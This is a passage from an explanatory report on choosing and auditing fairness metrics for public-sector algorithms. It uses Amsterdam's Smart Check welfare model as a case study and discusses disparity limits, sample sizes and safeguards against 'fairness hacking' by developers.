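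Chen and colleagues used only one metric in each scenario, so their results show that features can interfere with each other even when they share a metric, but not whether mixing metrics makes the interference better or worse. In their 2025 work on several sensitive features, Yang and colleagues also apply one notion of fairness to all the combined groups. Their best possible rule sets each person's cut-off according to the probability that the person belongs to each group. If the model can't use race, the rule requires estimating race from the rest of the record, which an agency that chose unawareness would probably find hard to accept.

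### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of an investigation published in 2025, draws on the city's code, documents and test results. Smart Check used 15 features, such as income, assets and housing. It left out gender and nationality, though its developers knew that other features could act as proxies for them. They trained the model on past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff were partly subjective in judging which applications deserved investigation.

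The results that the city shared cover gender, age, Dutch citizenship, Western or non-Western nationality, and parenthood. The original model's results by citizenship depend heavily on the metric:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

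The city chose the metric in the third row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth metric, a form of the outcome test, as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The gap between the groups looks smaller under the city's chosen metric, which counts all applicants, than under the false positive rate, which counts only those who did not merit investigation. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged by the first measure and 70% more likely by the second. These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the city's standard exactly, but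 the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

Amsterdam applied one metric to every feature but corrected the model for only one feature, nationality. The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers therefore reweighted the training records. Among applications that merited investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality, and among the rest, to those from people with a non-Western nationality. When they tested the new model on applications from 2021 and 2022, the gap almost disappeared.

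The correction widened other gaps. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and this difference grew. The gap on the outcome test by citizenship also grew. When base rates differ, a useful model can't satisfy all these metrics exactly, but a model with large gaps on several of them can sometimes improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such trade-offs as unavoidable.

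The city was optimistic before the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check claims that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry dates the pilot to April–July 2023, but Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August. During the pilot, the model screened all incoming applications, and staff checked every flagged application before any full investigation.

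The live results were very different. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city also ended up with more investigations, although it had wanted fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem hardly changed.

A cut-off that was too low probably explains the extra investigations, but not why the gaps reversed. Caseworkers had already shown a similar pattern before the model was used, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Since staff decided which flags were wrong, the results may reflect their judgements as well as the model's predictions.

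The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that included welfare recipients. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that the council "sharply criticized the project". Both accounts may be accurate, since criticism can be valuable, but the first omits the council's objections.

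In late November 2023 the city announced that it was ending the pilot, and in autumn 2024 it dropped the whole project under growing political pressure. People involved still disagree about the lesson. An account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website contrasts the views of Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot and saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer system, and the critic Hans de Zwart, who thought no technical change could remove the risk to recipients' rights. The pilot can't settle that dispute, but it does show that a correction that works on past applications can fail within months on new ones.

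### What to measure before and after a correction

A developer should start by counting true and false positives and negatives for every group of every feature, including features the correction doesn't target. All the group metrics at a given cut-off can be calculated from these four counts. Amsterdam supplied them for eight ways of grouping applicants, before and after the reweighting, so Lighthouse Reports could find the wider gap for full-time parents on a metric the city hadn't chosen. The developer should also produce these counts for combined groups that have enough cases. The flip test and consistency need separate runs.

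Both models should be tested on the same records, which the developer has not used for training or for choosing weights. The comparison should include the cut-off that staff will use. Counting the people whose predictions change is also useful. Families would care whether a gap shrinks because the model stops flagging low-risk families in one group or because it starts flagging more of them in the other.

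Repeating the training with different random splits of the data, as Chen and colleagues did, helps separate a real change from noise. The number of cases also matters. If a pilot wrongly flagged 20% of 200 men and 24.4% of 200 women, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but that difference could easily arise by chance. With 2,000 of each, the same difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

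Once the tool is live, staff need to investigate a random sample of the cases it doesn't flag. Otherwise the agency can't count missed cases or calculate a false positive rate. Amsterdam's metric is more practical here because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of each group.

The agency should also keep some randomly chosen cases under the old procedure. Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't tell whether women would have fared better without Smart Check.

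## Setting limits and reporting results so that metric choice cannot hide unfairness

Few tools will score perfectly on any fairness metric, so an agency also has to decide how large a gap it will accept. This disparity limit affects whether a tool is judged fair as much as the choice of metric does. A developer who can change the metrics, limits and list of features after seeing the results can make many unfair tools look fair.

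### Limits on ratios and limits on differences

The two most common limits are 20% for ratios and 10% for differences. The 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which requires the ratio of two selection rates to be at least 80%. According to *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data* (2021), a model can count as fair if its gap on statistical parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity is under 10 points. For the ratio version of statistical parity, the accepted range is 0.8 to 1.25. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) still lists the four-fifths rule among the established standards, along with New York City's ratios and the limits in Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit.

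Neither the 80% ratio limit nor the 10-point difference limit is always stricter. If a bank approves 50% of one group, both limits set the minimum for the other group at 40%. If it approves 90%, the minimum is 72% under the ratio limit and 80% under the difference limit. The difference limit is very lenient at low rates. A screening tool that flags 11% of one group and 2% of another passes it, although the tool flags the first group more than five times as often.

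The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A bank that approves 98% of one group and 92% of another has an approval ratio of 94%, but it rejects the second group four times as often as the first.

People without AI expertise may want tighter limits. In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues had 26 such people choose features and metrics for a credit model and set a limit between 0% and 100% for each pair.

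| Feature and metric | People who chose this pair | Average limit |
|---|---|---|
| Age, flip test | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone, flip test | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents, conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker, equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that participants were stricter than experts, but each average comes from only a few people, who often disagreed. The six limits for telephone ranged from 0% to 10%. One participant accepted 40% for gender, and another accepted 20% for both age and foreign worker status. Participants could also set low limits without weighing any loss of accuracy, because the study didn't show them how a stricter limit would affect the model's accuracy. Some participants started out wanting perfect fairness and became more tolerant once they thought about what was feasible.

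### What a 5% limit allows under different metrics

The comparison with experts' limits also mixes metrics. The model's test set had 200 applicants, 145 men and 55 women. Suppose that 100 of the men and 40 of the women were truly creditworthy. A 5% limit for gender would then allow very different things:

| Metric | Largest departure allowed by a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| Flip test | 10 of the 200 applicants get a different prediction when their gender changes |
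| Consistency | 10 applicants differ from all five of their neighbours, or 50 differ from one neighbour each |
| Statistical parity | A gap equivalent to about 3 of the 55 women |
| Equal opportunity | A gap equivalent to 2 of the 40 creditworthy women |
| Equal false positive rates | A gap equivalent to less than 1 of the 15 other women |

Equalized odds uses the larger of the last two gaps, so it is at least as strict as either. The flip test is much easier to satisfy, because a model that ignores gender passes it perfectly. So participants' average limits of 3.20% for foreign worker and 6.00% for age don't show that they cared more about foreign workers.

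Conditional statistical parity splits the groups further. The study's software compared men and women with similar lengths of employment. Among applicants who were unemployed or had worked for less than a year, the model predicted good credit for 17 of 23 men and 16 of 20 women. The 6-point gap exceeds a 5% limit. If the model had predicted good credit for one more man, the gap would have been under 2 points.

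Luo and colleagues acknowledge that limits may not be comparable across metrics and suggest converting all metrics to a common scale from 0 to 1. But the eight metrics in their study already fit that scale. It would be more useful to translate each limit into its effects on people, such as the number of creditworthy women the bank would wrongly reject per 1,000 applications.

Another option is to base the limit on the gap that existed before the tool was introduced. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests this for auditors. In Allegheny County, the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 7.8 points before the screening tool, so a tool with a wider gap would fail. This limit prevents the agency from making things worse, but it accepts whatever unfairness already existed.

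### Gaps that the data cannot measure

Even a sensible limit is of little use if the test set is too small to check it. Suppose the credit model approves about 85% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, measured on 100 men and 40 women. The margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.85 × 0.15/40) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way. If the measured gap were 3 points in favour of men, the true gap could be anywhere from 16 points in favour of men to 10 points in favour of women. No one could tell from this test whether the model met a limit of 5 points.

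Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 390 creditworthy people in each group. With 40 creditworthy women in every 200 applicants, the bank would need almost 2,000 applicants, twice the size of the German credit dataset. A margin of 3.2 points would take about 960 creditworthy people per group. Even then, with a margin as wide as the limit, the bank could confirm that the model complies only if the measured gap were zero.

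The metric affects how much data an auditor needs. For a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues calculated how many people an auditor would have to test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between its results for white and Black Americans.

| Metric | Gap in the example | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9 points | 855 |
| True positive rate | 11 points | 1,379 |
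| Outcome test | 6 points | 4,364 |
| False positive rate | 3 points | 6,540 |

These numbers are for detecting any gap. To show that a gap exceeds a limit, the auditor has to detect the excess, and the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of that excess. For statistical parity, a limit of 5 points raises the number needed from 855 to about 4,000.

An agency that chooses a different metric for each feature may therefore detect unfairness on one feature but not on another. If it uses statistical parity for race and compares false positive rates by disability, the same 1,000 records might be enough to detect a racial gap but too few to detect a serious gap by disability. The agency should check that it has enough data for each pair of feature and metric before it adopts the specification. Singh and colleagues also point out that sampling equal numbers from each group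 isn't always the most efficient approach. It is better to sample more people from the group whose results vary more.

A developer can also exploit a lack of data by reporting "no significant gap", because nearly every test will find none if there are few enough records. The report should instead give the range of plausible gaps and state whether the whole range is within the limit. Himmelreich and colleagues found that metrics that account for this uncertainty encourage developers to collect more data.

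Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, before they count as evidence of bias. For example, if a bank rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% standard for significance, so even four rejections out of four would not count as evidence of bias. The bank should report such a group as untested rather than as having passed.

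### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how a developer could hide unfairness by choosing what to test and report. They took the name from "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. A developer might instead want a test that finds no significant discrimination. To get one, it could change the list of features while keeping the same metric, or change the metric while keeping the same feature.

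They demonstrated both on data from a US survey of medical spending. Their model predicted people's use of healthcare with 86.4% accuracy, and they tested it on 134 features that each divide people into two groups. The racial gaps below are in percentage points, and a range that includes zero means the gap isn't significant.

| Metric | Gap by race | Range when testing race alone | Range after correcting for 134 features |
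|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Overall error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

The correction is reasonable, because anyone who tests 134 features will find some gaps by chance. But a company could make a racial gap look insignificant by testing dozens of features that nobody is worried about. With a correction for six features instead of 134, the range for the error rate would be about 1.4 to 11.4 points, so the gap would still be significant. The company should therefore have to commit to the list of features before the test.

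Changing the metric could reverse the apparent direction of unfairness. For race, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. For a feature recording whether someone was widowed, two metrics indicated bias against widowed people and the other ten indicated bias against everyone else. These counts don't show how large the gaps were, and some gaps may be too small to matter.

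In a simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made a hypothetical algorithm's accuracy 70 percentage points higher for one group than for the other, yet three metrics, including statistical parity, showed no bias. Suppose that half of each group is truly high-risk, and that a tool classifies 95% of cases correctly in one group and 25% in the other, for both high-risk and low-risk cases. In the first group it flags 95% of high-risk cases and 5% of low-risk ones, and in the second it flags 25% and 75%. It therefore flags half of each group, which satisfies statistical parity. It also passes "average odds", which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, because the two 70-point gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out. The third metric compares base rates, which don't depend on the predictions.

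Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but they add that they can't claim ProPublica or the developer did it intentionally. The label doesn't fit the dispute well, because hacking requires someone to look at several results and hide the bad ones, while each side here openly defended a metric it considered appropriate.

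Clear evidence that researchers choose metrics to hide unfairness is much harder to find than evidence that they could. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler surveyed 312 articles that assessed predictive algorithms on real data. The articles used 144 distinct metrics, but the median article used only three. Three quarters justified their metrics only by citing earlier work that had used them, and 4.8% gave evidence that the metrics were valid in the context where they were applied. None reported consulting the people the algorithm was applied to. Researchers who choose metrics out of habit aren't necessarily hiding anything, but readers can't tell whether the metrics in an article were the only ones the researchers tried.

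### How much a late choice helps

A simple calculation shows how much a developer can gain by choosing metrics after seeing the results. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of passing any one metric on any one feature, and all the results are independent. The developer can choose from eight metrics and must report a pass on six features.

| What the developer chooses after seeing the results | Chance of reporting six passes |
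|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07% |
| One of the eight metrics, for all six features | 1 − (1 − 0.3⁶)⁸ ≈ 0.6% |
| The best metric for each feature | (1 − 0.7⁸)⁶ ≈ 70% |

In the last row, the system fails all eight metrics on a given feature only 0.7⁸ ≈ 5.8% of the time, so the developer can nearly always find one that it passes. This makes the system about 1,000 times as likely to pass as it would be if the developer had fixed the metrics in advance.

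The first row applies to feature-specific choices too. If the developer chooses six different metrics beforehand, the chance of passing all six is still 0.07%. Varying the metric by feature becomes a problem only when the developer can see the results before choosing, or when outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

The assumption of independence is artificial. Two extreme cases show how much it matters:

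- If all eight metrics always agreed about a feature, choosing between them would be useless, and the chance would be 0.07% in every row.
- If each metric gave the same verdict on all six features, but the metrics were independent of one another, the chance would be 30% with a metric fixed in advance. It would be 94% with either kind of late choice, so a uniform choice would offer no protection.

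Real results lie somewhere in between. Some metrics tend to disagree, as equalized odds and statistical parity do when base rates differ. Such disagreement makes a pass on at least one metric more likely, so the advantage of choosing late could be even greater than in the table.

### Manipulating a single metric

Requiring the same metric for every feature would not prevent manipulation, because the developer could choose which features to report and gain almost as much as by choosing the metrics. If the system has 20 features, as the German credit data does, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing the metric, there is a 58% chance that at least six will pass. The developer could then publish only those.

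Fixing the feature and the metric still leaves many choices open. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They tested every model for equalized odds by race in 28 ways. They either compared white people with everyone else combined, or kept nine racial groups separate and took the largest gap between any two. They also either kept or dropped certain groups. The test data covered everyone, only US citizens, or only residents of one place, such as Los Angeles.

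For 94.5% of the models, the largest and smallest measured gaps differed by at least 90 percentage points. One model, whose results varied about as much as is typical, had a gap of 64 points when tested on everyone, with each racial group compared separately. Simson and colleagues reduced the measured gap to zero, with the same predictions, by testing the model differently.

Some of this variation is probably noise. When the groups are separate, the largest gap can come from a tiny group. The smallest made up only 0.01% of the data, and in a group that small, one person can change an error rate from 0% to 100%. But combining all the minorities can hide real differences between them, and dropping the small groups leaves them unprotected.

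The risk of manipulation is therefore a reason to fix the entire test in advance, including the groups, the test data and the cut-off. It is also a reason to use a uniform metric where outsiders can't check when the developer made these choices, since that at least removes one of the easiest ways to cheat.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

An agency could record its decisions about each feature in a short public document before anyone runs the test. For race in a child welfare screening tool, the entry might look like this:

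| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | The county's recorded racial groups, each separate, and each combined with age |
| Metric and reason | Statistical parity, because investigators' records may be biased by race |
| Limit and reason | 7.8 points, the gap in workers' decisions before the tool |
| Data and cut-off | All referrals from the past year not used in training, with a cut-off of 15 |
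| Reason to change the metric | A blind review finds the records equally accurate for each group |
| Next review | Six months after the tool goes live |

Meding and Hagendorff similarly recommend that researchers register their features, metrics and reasons before they collect data. The main weakness of registering in advance is that a developer can often predict the results. Someone who knows that base rates differ between groups can guess which metrics a tool will fail and write a plausible reason for avoiding them. The reasons should therefore rest on facts that an outsider can check, such as the accuracy of the records.

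Members of the public who are consulted should also choose metrics and limits before they see the model's results. When Luo and colleagues had people set limits for a credit model, the participants chose metrics and limits while looking at charts of the results. Those participants had nothing to gain from the model passing, but an agency's staff or a bank's customers might. Hiding the results takes away examples that help people learn the metrics, which nine participants said took considerable time and effort to understand. An agency could explain the metrics with results from an invented model and reveal the real results only after the panel has chosen.

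The second safeguard is to publish the results for every feature on every metric, not only the chosen ones. For the group metrics, the simplest way is to publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives. Simson and colleagues would also publish the results of every reasonable way of running the test, which takes little computing power when the model is already fixed.

Meding and Hagendorff question reporting every metric because different metrics reflect different ideas of fairness and may contradict one another. They think researchers should report only the metrics they can justify, but they also admit that a full set of results can expose hidden moral assumptions. A full table can also show gaps that arise by chance. Six features and six group metrics give 36 results, and even a perfectly fair tool would show about two significant gaps at the usual 5% standard. Critics could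 then cite only those gaps, just as a company could cite only the passes. The agency can reduce this risk by marking which metrics it chose in advance and giving a margin of error for every result. For tiny groups, it may have to withhold exact counts to protect people's privacy.

Outside review is most useful when an agency wants to change its specification. A reviewer can ask which results the staff had already seen, and can require them to keep publishing the old metric next to the new one for a while, so that everyone can see if the tool fails the old metric and passes the new one. But the reviewer needs access to the data and the model, and Meding and Hagendorff point out that hacking is difficult to detect in proprietary algorithms.

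New York City's law on hiring tools shows how weak outside review can be. The law fixes the metric, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors still decide much else, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Some employers may have withheld bad results, but others may not have used such tools. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500 or more, which is unlikely to worry a large company.

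Reporting results for groups defined by more than one feature, such as infants of one race, makes it harder to hide a problem behind averages. Where these groups are too small to test, an agency can pool several years of data or sample more people from them. Before the test, it should decide which groups to merge, because merging them afterwards can also hide a gap.

Finally, the agency needs a date for reviewing the specification. New York requires an audit within the year before an employer uses a tool. A year may be too long for a new system, since Amsterdam's correction to its welfare model failed in a pilot of only about three months. But reviewing too often gives the agency more chances to replace a metric that the tool has started to fail. Staff should therefore begin each scheduled review with the facts that the agency said would change its mind, and settle whether those facts have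 changed before looking at the new fairness results.
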